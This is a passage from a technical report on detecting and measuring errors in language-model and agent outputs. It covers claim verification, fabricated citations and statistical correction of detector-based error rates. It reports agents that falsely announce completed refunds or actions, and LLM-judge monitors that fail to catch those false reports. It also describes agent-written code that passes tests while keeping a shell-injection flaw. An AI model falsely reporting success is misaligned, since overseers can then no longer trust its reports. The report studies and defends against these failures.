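The best evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. For example, a small model might make 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 1,000 answers, while a larger one makes 10 of each. A detector that caught all the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones would have a recall of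 80% on the small model and 50% on the large one. It would miss 10 errors from each model, although the larger model would make fewer errors in total.

Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so. In the smallest Qwen3 model Chakrabarti tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but those claims were more likely to follow one another.

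The evidence on frontier models is mostly about stated confidence, and it differs between models, as with GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5. A team that uses a closed model can still test stated confidence and repeated sampling on a few hundred of its own outputs with known answers. It should separately count the errors that the model repeats in every sample, because their share limits what any detector based on disagreement between samples can catch.

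## Checking outputs against sources and system records

Checking outputs against documents or databases can expose confident errors that semantic entropy misses because the model repeats them in every sample. However, a checker may search for the wrong evidence or accept a passage that supports only part of a statement.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose a pipeline that summarizes medical papers writes, "The drug halved relapses in adults and caused no serious side effects (Lee, 2021)." Software can check this sentence in four steps:

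1. Split it into claims, here one about relapses and one about side effects.
2. Find the passages that bear on each claim.
3. Test whether those passages support the claim.
4. Confirm that the cited paper exists.

Splitting a compound statement matters because one of its claims may be true and the other false. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the software treated a compound statement as one claim and accepted it when the evidence supported only part of it. In the example, a passage about relapses could lead the software to accept the claim about side effects without checking it.

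Splitting can also remove context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the software shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI or health care, and the checker will reject a true sentence. Without context, the checker can also match a true claim to the wrong evidence. A sentence may describe Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the software reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building architect named John Miller will support it.

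To test for missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately and compare the verdicts. The podcast claim fails because its verdict changes. The Miller claim gets the same verdict both times, so the tester must also check whether the evidence for the original claim supports the fuller version. A vague claim can still pass, such as one about "the court" that halted the Florida recount, because only one court fits that description.

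Metropolitansky and Larson also built a splitter called Claimify. It uses a language model to discard text with nothing to verify, resolve ambiguous wording and write out the remaining claims. If it cannot resolve an ambiguity, it skips the whole sentence, even when part of the sentence is clear. Skipping the sentence is safer than guessing its meaning and checking the guess, but a pipeline should list the skipped sentences as unchecked. Otherwise, readers may take a report with no flagged claims to mean that all the text was checked.

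People also find it hard to decide what counts as a factual claim. Three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers by whether they contained one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.44 when they first practiced but had reached 0.72 by the last round.

### Finding evidence and testing support

A true claim looks unsupported if the search misses the relevant passage, and looks false if the search returns a web page written before the claim became true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* warns that better ways of splitting up claims do not remove these errors, which are especially common when claims are time-sensitive and the evidence comes from the open web.

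The next step is to decide whether a passage supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models for this purpose, trained on realistic factual errors constructed with GPT-4 so that they would check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. The best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of existing tests at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Cost matters because an answer with 20 claims needs at least 20 checks.

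Results depend heavily on the choice of checker. Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims by whether they followed from their source sentences. The labels from a ready-made model for this task differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while those from a prompted GPT-4o differed on five.

A passage can also support a claim that another part of the source undermines. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls the undermining evidence an "undercutter". Lee's abstract might say that relapses halved, while a later table shows that this was true only of patients who finished the treatment. A checker that reads only the abstract will accept the claim. *The Warrant Gap* reduces the damage from splitting claims into fragments by scoring each retrieved passage against the full original claim. This can still miss undercutters, because they may lie outside the retrieved passages.

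### Confirming that a cited work exists

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a manual check of suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The researchers searched for each reference by its link, identifier, page numbers or venue, and by title if those details were missing or insufficient. They counted a reference as invented if they found no matching work, or if the closest match differed in at least two key attributes, such as title and authors. This rule avoids false accusations but misses some altered references.

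*CheckIfExist* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which found over 100 invented citations in at least 53 papers. Every one had passed at least three reviewers. Some citations referred to real papers but had reworded titles, or guessed first names in place of authors' initials. A wrong first name changes only one attribute, so the citation would still pass the two-attribute rule.

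A failed search does not prove that a cited work does not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, narrowed one set of 904 candidates to 239 with no title match. The researchers then looked for publication records for the 239, and a second reviewer searched again for any they could not find. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it also contained demonstrably fabricated details, so a missing author or venue was not enough.

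*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how far the share of unmatched reference titles has risen above its level before language models, when most mismatches came from formatting problems or works that the main databases do not index. This method can estimate how common false references are across a literature, but an editor cannot use it to identify individual ones.

Automatic tools share these difficulties. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on documents with known hallucinated citations. The tools often gave useful early warnings, but they misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. A "not found" result is therefore a reason for a person to check the reference, not for software to delete it. Fan and colleagues found that when models could search the web, the larger problem was claims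 that a real source did not support. Even a tool that detected every hallucinated citation would leave that problem unsolved.

### Known facts, wrong answer

A model can contain every fact needed to answer a question and still combine them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions called Scientist QA. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both except for one fact. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

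The test covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower reasoning level, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. Some of the facts it appeared to know were probably lucky guesses, because the separate questions had yes-or-no answers and a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

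Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association outweighs the deciding fact. In their mathematical model, each candidate answer starts with a weight that reflects how often the association behind it appeared in training. The question can multiply or divide each weight by at most a factor *B*. If each association leads clearly to its own answer, the wrong answer wins whenever its starting weight is more than *B*² times the right answer's. With *B* = 3, the misleading association would have to be more than nine times as common. The researchers could not measure these weights in commercial models, so the experiment does not test the formula directly. It rules out a simple preference for famous names, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

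One check for these errors that takes little work is to ask the separate questions and see whether the answers fit the model's choice. For Claude at the lower level, this could expose at least the 61% of errors where both separate answers were right. It would also raise false alarms when a separate answer was wrong. Hu and colleagues propose such checks but have not evaluated them.

The table gives the AUROC for six of the existing detectors compared on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, on all questions and on those where the model knew both facts.

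| Detector | Evidence supplied | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of middle layers | None | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| SAPLMA probe | None | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| SelfCheckGPT | None | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | Full profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Full profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy did little better than chance, as one would expect if the model usually repeated the same choice. Stated confidence was also unreliable in the larger models. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning averaged 85 whether it was right or wrong, although Gemini at its lower reasoning level averaged 97 when right and 76 when wrong.

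The unilateral version of MiniCheck tests the chosen scientist alone, while the contrastive version compares the support for both. The comparison probably helps because profiles list the prizes people won, not the ones they didn't. Witten's profile might not mention the Nobel Prize, so on its own it offers little support for the statement that he never received it, but Einstein's profile lists the prize and rules him out.

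MiniCheck had the full, correct profiles of both scientists, which were also the basis for the questions. The other detectors had no evidence, so the table does not compare methods on equal terms. A real pipeline would first have to find the profiles, and its results would depend on that search. A pipeline that already had the profiles would do better to give them to the model before it answered. When Hu and colleagues put both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst error rate was 3.4%.

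Supplying the facts in advance does not always prevent errors. The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions, such as whether to tow a trailer to a brake inspection or walk there without it, and included the deciding constraint in each prompt. The same four models chose the tempting but useless option in 3.6% to 36.4% of cases.

### Reports of completed actions

When an agent says it has issued a refund, the relevant evidence is the payment record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured how often such reports are false. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. At the end of each run, software compares the system's final state with the state the task required. Of the 9,876 runs Advani collected from eight models, 1,730 had failed.

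Advani searched each failed run's closing message for fixed word patterns to separate false successes from honest failures. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both sets or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Manual labels matched the pattern-based labels in 91.5% of 200 clear cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

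False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 48% in retail, or roughly one in ten of all runs in those two domains. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, false successes made up only 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify the result. But the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and that domain also differed from the others in other ways.

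The labels may overstate the problem slightly. A failed run shows that the final state was wrong, but not that every statement in the closing message was false. An agent that correctly reported a cancellation but did not issue the accompanying refund could count as a false success.

### Why judges missed false success

The usual way to monitor agents is to have a language model read each run and judge whether the task was done. Advani tested five models as judges on a sample of about 300 runs, with five kinds of instruction. Some judges had a checklist, and others saw the run without the agent's messages. Each judge's best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones ranged from 0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, but none scored above 0.63 with it. All five are older models, so current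 ones may do better.

Simple text classifiers scored about 0.83 to 0.85, even on tasks that were not in the training set. One uses only counts of words and word pairs, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns which are typical of false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. It learned from thousands of labeled runs, while the judges had none.

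Advani argues that judges mistake confident language for evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the real outcome. Confident language explains only part of the problem, because removing the agent's messages helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 without the closing message and to 0.61 without any of the agent's messages.

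The classifiers' scores raise a different worry. Advani derived the labels from the wording of the closing message, so a classifier that reads the same message might only be rediscovering the word patterns. Three tests address this:

- Removing the 30 most influential terms lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
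- A second benchmark, AppWorld, provided labels that did not depend on wording. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check the result. A classifier that read only the sequence of API calls scored 0.953.

The first two tests are reassuring, although they seem to have used an easier split of the data in which training and test runs could share tasks. The AppWorld result is more seriously limited because its classifier separated false successes from failures the agent reported, whereas an operator needs to separate false successes from real ones. The agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already makes the distinction that was tested.

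The same choice undermines the AppWorld result for judges, whose best score was 0.54. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in that sample had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5. The study's evidence against judges therefore rests on tau2-bench.

Advani's comparison of the two methods when each flags 10% of runs for review is also misleading. The classifier finds 72% of false successes with 50% precision, and the best judge finds 13% with 58% precision. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about 22% of the false successes in its sample by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC figures do not have this problem, and they still favor the classifier.

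Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at that rate were false alarms. It works best on the type of task it was trained on. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Such a classifier can help decide which runs to review first, but it does not use the payment record. A pipeline that can query that record should check directly that a refund exists for the right order and amount.

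### Withholding suspect results

System records can also be wrong. For example, some research APIs ignore a misnamed filter and return a plausible but incorrect count. In a November 2026 study, Dip and colleagues tested ways to stop agents from passing on such counts. Their tool, SilentGuard, works in the harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls. It sends extra queries and checks whether the answers are consistent.

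For a count, the check uses a simple identity. The records that meet a condition and the records that don't must add up to the total:

*N*(tumor and passed) + *N*(tumor and not passed) = *N*(tumor)

Suppose a catalog holds 120 tumor samples, of which 90 passed quality control. The harness queries the API for the number of samples that passed, the number that did not, and the total, and checks that the first two add up to the third. A working API returns 90, 30 and 120. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 120 for all three queries, so the check fails. The harness repeats a failed check once and, if it fails again, removes the count from the result before the agent sees it. It also rejects any final answer based on an unverified count.

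The table shows what seven open models did when the catalog silently mishandled their requests, and how often they answered correctly when it worked.

| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when the catalog worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Judge without the extra queries, advising | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Judge without the extra queries, blocking | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
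| Judge with the extra queries, advising | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, blocking | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A judge that saw only the original response could not help, because the response contained no inconsistencies. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those cases. A plain warning from the harness was no better and left 70.1% of answers wrong. Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" made the warning much more effective, though the error rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count kept the error rate below 4% for every model.

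SilentGuard prevents errors almost entirely by abstaining. When the catalog was faulty, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined". The share of questions left unanswered depends on how often faults occur. If a quarter of the requests met a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of the questions, with 3.3% of its answers wrong. Unguarded agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

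The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the identity can expose. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from faults that kept the sums consistent. For example, an API might match "tumor" to every word with the same stem, in every query. A variant that tried to repair a bad count by another route returned more correct answers on these faults, but it also marked 49 wrong answers as verified.

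When agents had documentation with a wrong filter name for nine real public APIs, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%, so here the agents mostly recovered instead of abstaining. The improvement came from a different check, which compares each request with the API's published parameter list and rejects unknown names. That check alone did equally well, with 21.0% wrong answers. It probably helped agents recover because its rejections listed the valid names.

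The parameter check cannot detect a bad value under a valid parameter name. In a separate test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for one API, and every answer was wrong when only the parameter check was used. SilentGuard also repeats a query with a different value to see whether the count changes. With both checks, 20.0% of answers were wrong and 77.1% were "cannot be determined".

### Code that passes its tests

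Tests are the usual evidence that agent-written code works, but they cover only the behavior someone thought to test. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and collected 1,030 usable traces. Automatic security checks flagged 252 traces in which the code ran and passed its functional tests, and a manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

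In one case, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input, which lets an attacker run commands of their own. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs. Bai and colleagues sorted the confirmed failures into three groups:

- Omission (48.2%): the agent left out a necessary protection, as in the shell example.
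- Introduction (30.6%): the repair added a new weakness, such as a password written into the code.
- Inadequacy (21.2%): the agent added a protection that an attacker could bypass.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this percentage should not be read as the rate at which agents write insecure code. The researchers chose some tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and they did not manually review code that had passed the security checks. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than current models.

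Some of the frameworks include a reviewer agent, which rarely flagged the weakness in the 170 confirmed cases. Those cases exclude any weakness that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed, so they do not show that reviewer agents are useless. The recurrence of similar errors is better evidence against relying on them. On 26 tasks, which account for 107 of the confirmed failures, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness. Every framework used the same model and similar prompts, so a second agent built on that model may not provide an independent check.

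### Choosing a check

The best check is usually the one that uses the most direct evidence. A database query can settle whether a refund exists, while a judge that reads the conversation can only infer it. Judges are more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a passage supports a sentence, when they are given the passage.

| Output | Check to use | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
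| Citation | Look up the identifier, compare title, authors and venue, then read the cited passage | Works missing from databases and small alterations to real references |
| Summary of a document | Test each claim against the passages, using the full sentence for context | Conditions stated elsewhere in the document |
| Choice between candidates | Compare the evidence for every candidate | Errors in the retrieved evidence |
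| Report of a completed action | Query the record that the action should have changed | Actions that the customer needed but the agent never mentioned |
| Count from an API | Check parameter names, test the count with extra queries and withhold it if it fails | Faults that affect every query consistently |
| Code | Run functional tests, security analysis and tests with hostile inputs | Weaknesses that none of these tests covers |

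## Estimating the true error rate from imperfect detectors

Even a check against sources or system records misses some errors and flags some correct outputs, so the share of outputs it flags differs from the share that is wrong. A team that knows how often its detector makes each mistake can estimate the true error rate from the flag rate. It can also skip the detector and have people label a random sample of outputs.

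### From the flag rate to the true rate

The correction requires the detector's sensitivity, or recall, and its specificity, which is the share of correct outputs that it passes. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 examines 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. It flags 32 of the wrong outputs and 48 of the 960 correct ones, or 80 in all. The flag rate is 8%, twice the true error rate of 4%, and only 40% of the flags are real errors.

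In practice the team sees the 80 flags and has to work back to the 40 errors. Let *f* be the flag rate, *r* the true error rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come from wrong outputs that the detector catches and right outputs that it flags by mistake:

*f* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With the numbers above, the estimated true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and several recent papers apply it to LLM judges, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Papers differ on which outcome counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge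 accepts, which is specificity in this report.

### What a log of alarms leaves out

A failure log that records only the errors a detector flags will overrepresent the kinds of error the detector catches most often. Suppose a pipeline produces 50 invented citations and 50 misread sources, and its detector catches 90% of the invented citations but only 20% of the misreadings. The log will contain 45 invented citations and 10 misreadings, although the two errors are equally common.

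*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a severe case in an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge scored each test conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, while a separate gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the cart or the order confirmation. The judge had no category for such faults and scored 113 of them under brand voice, so a count by category would have made tone look like the agent's main problem. None of the notes affected the gate, which reacted only to missing replies, crashes and a few fixed checks.

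The formula cannot estimate how often a type of defect occurs if the gate never reacts to it. The gate then has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1 for that defect, which makes the denominator zero.

Deliberate searches for failures create a similar bias. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advises annotating at least 30 traces by hand and then letting an agent search for likely instances of the same failures. This finds kinds of error efficiently, but the counts partly reflect where the agent looked.

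### Why the estimate can be unstable

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect outputs equally often. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 1/*J* points, which is 1.3 points when *J* is 0.75 and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges of feedback on student programs recognized over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.2.

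When errors are rare, most outputs are correct, so a small mistake in the assumed specificity changes the estimated error rate more than a large mistake in the assumed sensitivity. The flag rate is 8% throughout the table.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.5% |

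If the specificity were below 0.92, false alarms alone would exceed 8% and the estimate would be negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This pushes the average estimate upward, because it raises only estimates that are too low. Simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) showed such overestimates when the true rate was at most 5% and the specificity at most 0.95, a range that includes the example above.

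### Measuring the detector on labeled outputs

To measure a detector, people label a set of outputs as right or wrong without seeing its verdicts. The share of wrong outputs that it flagged estimates the sensitivity, and the share of right outputs that it passed estimates the specificity. Both estimates are uncertain, and Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty into the final interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated error rate is approximately

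[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of outputs the detector scored, *m*₀ the number of labeled right outputs and *m*₁ the number of labeled wrong ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, apart from some adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the detector in the example scored 10,000 outputs and the team labeled 100 right and 100 wrong ones. The estimate is 4%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so it barely narrows down the error rate. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the team would label about 170 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, which would reduce the margin to 4.3 points.

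Labeling 200 random outputs and ignoring the detector would do better, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues derive a condition showing that, when a detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction cannot beat direct labeling at any error rate unless both are above about 85%. At an error rate of 4%, both need to be about 97%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

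A method called PPI++ combines the two approaches. It starts from the error rate in the labeled sample and adjusts for how far that sample's flag rate differs from the overall one:

estimate = labeled error rate + λ × (overall flag rate − labeled flag rate)

The weight λ depends on how informative the detector is, and is about 0.39 in the example. If 5% of the labeled sample is wrong, and the detector flags 10% of that sample but 8% of all outputs, the estimated error rate is 0.05 + 0.39 × (0.08 − 0.10), or 4.2%. With 200 random labels, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. As *J* approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the error rate in the human-labeled sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested.

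PPI++ needs labels from the same stream of outputs whose error rate it estimates. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use an older or deliberately balanced labelled set, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. A team that labels a fresh random sample each week should prefer PPI++. A team with only a fixed benchmark has to use Rogan–Gladen and will get a wider confidence interval.

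Fiedler also recommends that reports state whether a rate is corrected, how the labels were collected, and the sensitivity, specificity and *J* with their intervals. Estimates from small labeled samples are especially uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labeled rows for each of two conditions, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197. A detector that catches 20 of 20 labeled errors could still have a true sensitivity of only about 86%.

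Human labels contain errors too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with both reporting defects in 8 of the same conversations. They disagreed on 8 others, 7 of which had real defects that one annotator had missed.

### Auditing flagged and passed outputs

Reviewing only flagged outputs reveals the detector's false alarms but none of its misses. An audit therefore has to include a random sample of the outputs the detector passed.

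Suppose a detector flags 800 of a week's 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check 200 random flagged outputs and find 80 errors, then check 300 random passed outputs and find 3. Pooling the samples gives 83 errors in 500, or 16.6%, which is far too high because flagged outputs are overrepresented. Applying each sample's error rate to its whole group gives an estimated 320 errors among the flagged outputs and 92 among the passed ones. Together, these make up about 4.1% of all outputs.

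The same audit gives a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 320/412, or 78%. The sensitivity is less certain because it is based on only three misses. It would have been 91% with one miss and 63% with six. Even if the audit had found no misses in 300 unflagged outputs, the miss rate could still have been about 1%, or 92 errors in that week.

Teams can check high-stakes outputs more heavily and still estimate the overall error rate if they reweight the results. If reviewers audit one in five refunds above $1,000 and one in a hundred of all other outputs, each error counts as 5 in the first group and 100 in the second. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of labels for a cybersecurity benchmark, in which reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels and found two errors, or 2.2%. Both came from an oversampled group of 149 labels, of which reviewers had checked 25,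 so the weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%. The paper does not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some.

The model's stated confidence can also define the groups, even if it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that random sampling within each group and the weighting afterward make the estimate valid. Confidence only makes the audit more efficient, provided the groups have different error rates.

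A small pilot audit can show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used a pilot audit of 350 records labeled by a Qwen model and estimated 22 misses for every false positive, so the next round of checks went to unflagged records. With an extra labeling rule, the estimate was 2.7 misses for every false positive, and the next round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

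### Choosing a threshold

If reviewers can check only a fixed number of outputs, they should check those with the highest error scores. The threshold is then the score of the last output they check. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that this rule depends only on the ranking, so the scores do not have to be calibrated.

The review budget should depend on what errors and reviews cost. The table shows three thresholds for 1,000 outputs with 40 errors, assuming each review costs $2 and reviewers recognize every error they check.

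| Threshold | Flagged | Errors missed | Total cost at $5 per miss | At $10 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | $160 | $260 | $1,060 |
| Medium | 80 | 8 | $200 | $240 | $560 |
| Low | 200 | 2 | $410 | $420 | $500 |

The high threshold is cheapest when a miss costs $5, the medium one at $10 and the low one at $50. A team that can review only 100 of every 1,000 outputs cannot use the low threshold, whatever a miss costs.

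*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for a single item. Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds *h* + *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of review, *L* is the loss from an error and *h* is the chance that the item is still wrong after review. In the table, *h* is zero, so the cutoff is 20% at $10 per miss and 4% at $50. Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds 120 reviews that catch 6 errors, a rate of 5%, so the extra reviews are worthwhile only at $50 per miss. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, unlike the fixed-budget rule.

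When errors are rare, most of a good detector's flags can be false alarms. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), when 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of the best citation verifier's flags are correct. The paper recommends a verifier with few false alarms if reviewers' time is the main constraint, and one with high recall if missing a fabrication is much worse than doing an extra check.

A ranking can also send reviewers to the wrong errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test on financial questions, reviewing the 20% of answers with the worst output-based scores caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors. Reviewing a random 20% would catch 20% on average. Probes of the model's hidden states caught 26% to 40%. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on an error's impact, whether a reviewer can fix it and how much the review costs.

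### When the measurements go out of date

A detector's measured sensitivity and specificity apply to one version of the detector, one threshold and one kind of output. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a judge can drift away from human judgment when only the cases change. For example, new users may ask questions whose answers the judge grades badly.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change with the model it grades. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two models. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models made it look 33 points less accurate.

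The error rate can double with almost no change in the flag rate. Suppose a new model raises the error rate in the running example from 4% to 8%, but its errors are harder to spot, so the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The detector now flags 7.8% of outputs instead of 8%, and the formula, still using the old sensitivity, gives an error rate of 3.7%. An audit of 300 passed outputs would reveal the change, because reviewers would find about 16 errors on average instead of 3.

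*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as the term for a failure during which every measurement in use looks normal. Of 36 publicly documented incidents in Bajaj's dataset, 19 were silent failures, which people discovered only through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The five caused by faulty evaluation took a median of 30 days to detect. These figures describe incidents serious enough to become public. Bajaj assigned the labels, though a second annotator agreed on all 20 incidents in a subset.

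In a simulation in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs collapsed. Bajaj cites this as an empirical example, but Pandey designed the simulation to hold accuracy steady. It illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens.

A falling score may also mean that the judge has changed, not the product. To tell the two apart, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) sets aside 200 human-labeled items and has the current judge rescore one of them for every five new outputs. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A stricter judge prompt lowered scores, which could be mistaken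 for a decline in the product, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Li used a test designed for continuous checking, which had a false-alarm rate of 3%.

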